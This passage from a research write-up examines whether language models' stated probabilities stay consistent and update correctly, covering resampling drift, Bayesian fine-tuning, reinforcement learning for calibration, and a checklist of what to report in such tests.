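For example, suppose the model has a 60% probability of answering B next. Writing B may raise the probability of B to 70%, and writing something else may lower it to 45%, because the average is still 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. If the average instead moves to 65%, the model's probabilities are drifting even though it has learned nothing about the question.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers shortened this phase in two ways. They either asked the question in the ordinary way several times and put these "seed" answers at the start of the sequence, or fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. The table shows the results for Llama on three sets of questions. Its Brier scores are for questions with several options, so they aren't comparable with the scores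 for the disks.

| Method | Accuracy: TinyMMLU | Accuracy: ARC | Accuracy: CommonsenseQA | Brier: TinyMMLU | Brier: ARC | Brier: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 0.563 | 0.298 | 0.345 |
| Resampled, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 0.625 | 0.522 | 0.643 |
| Resampled, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 0.509 | 0.328 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 0.512 | 0.287 | 0.330 |

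Resampling without seeds made the answers much worse, even though the probabilities eventually settled. Using five seeds restored accuracy but improved the Brier score on only one of the three sets. The fine-tuned model with seeds had better Brier scores than direct questioning on all three sets, though two of the gains were small. The researchers warn that the method stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".

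They didn't test the method in embedded tasks. Their main experiments used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and stand-alone multiple-choice questions. The method also stabilises the probability that a model writes a particular answer, not a stated probability of failure.

One could apply a related measure to an agent's stated probabilities without waiting for outcomes. *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a straight line that uses a model's starting probability to predict how much that probability will change. If cases that start at 30% fall to 26% on average and cases that start at 70% rise to 74%, the slope is 0.2, and the model is becoming more entrenched in its initial view. Noise in the starting probabilities lowers the slope, because an accidentally high answer tends to be followed by a lower one. It is therefore best to average several answers at each point.

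### Training models to update correctly

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn which flights a user prefers. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then sees which one the user prefers. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a probability for every possible combination of preferences and updates these probabilities after each choice.

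The study compared copies of Gemma 2 9B from earlier work by Qiu and colleagues. One copy had learned from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and another from the users' true choices. On new conversations, the Bayes-trained copy agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the choice-trained copy 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the Bayes-trained copy got it wrong, it usually leaned towards the assistant's second choice. (Agreement with the assistant is what its training rewarded, so some advantage on this measure was to be expected.)

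To find the source of the difference, the researchers used probes to read each copy's beliefs about the user from its activations, then put these beliefs into the correct formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayes-trained copy's agreement by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, but raised the choice-trained copy's by 9 points, to 78%. The Bayes-trained copy was therefore already using nearly all the information the probes could find, while the choice-trained copy had information that its recommendations didn't reflect.

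This gain hasn't been tested in embedded tasks either. The conversation has several rounds, but its only task is recommending a flight, and the copies never state a probability or see the same evidence in a second setting. An interesting follow-up would test whether a Bayes-trained model still updates correctly when recommending flights is one part of a long trip-planning task.

Sun and colleagues come closer to answering that, because they tested whether training in one format helps in another. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. In one version, the model received a reward of 1 − (p̂ − p*)² for stating p̂ when the true posterior was p*. Other versions rewarded good decisions, trained both skills in separate exercises, or used a two-turn sequence in which the model stated a probability and then acted on it.

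Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities much more than the decisions made in separate conversations, while rewarding decisions mainly improved the decisions. The two-turn training was among the most effective methods when the test had the same two turns, but its benefit shrank when the model had to act without seeing its stated probability. Training the two skills in separate exercises improved results in both formats. All the methods carried over to thresholds the model had not seen in training, and the main results were similar with Llama 3.1 8B.

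Neither format is a long task with its own goal, so the gain hasn't been tested in such tasks. But if moving a question from one conversation to another can remove part of the benefit, a developer shouldn't assume that training on bare questions about disks will correct the answer in a maintenance run.

### Why agreement is not enough

The quickest way to eliminate the difference for disk 17 is to tell the model in the bare question that it answered 30% in the task. It may well repeat that number. The difference would then be zero, but the bare answers would be less accurate, with their Brier score rising from 0.083 to 0.127.

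More careful attempts can fail too. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model several logically related questions and adjusted the answers until nobody could profit by betting on the contradictions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used in the adjustment, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. Yet across the different forecasters in the same study, the more consistent ones did tend to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks. Good forecasters are consistent because they understand the events. Forcing the numbers to agree adds no such understanding. (The models date from 2024, and newer ones might use the related questions better.)

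Making actions agree with probabilities carries the same risk. Suppose the agent states a probability of 30% for disk 17 but leaves it in place. Acting on that probability would mean replacing the disk, but at the true probability of 9.2%, replacing it would add 0.54 to the expected cost. Sun and colleagues found errors that partly cancelled like this in one of their tasks, where the model's actions were on average better than its stated probabilities implied. Any test of a remedy should therefore measure accuracy and costs, as well as the gap, before and after the remedy.

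### What to report

Readers can interpret a consistency test only if they know what the experimenter compared. They also need to know when the test was run, because results can change within days, as they did in Bronder's colour-code test.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Versions | The full text of the bare question and the embedded task, with the correct posterior for each or the reason why none is available |
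| Models and dates | Exact model names, reasoning settings, tools, sampling settings and the dates of all runs |
| Elicitation | The wording of the probability question, whether it went to a branch or a fresh instance, and the numbers of runs and answers per run |
| Noise floor | The difference between repeated batches of the same version and between harmless rewordings |
| Differences per case | Both answers for every case, the mean signed difference and the root mean square difference, with confidence intervals |
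| Actions | What the agent did in each case, the costs or threshold it was given, and the action each stated probability implies |
| Outcomes | What turned out to be true in each case, including those where the agent did nothing, and the Brier score of each version |
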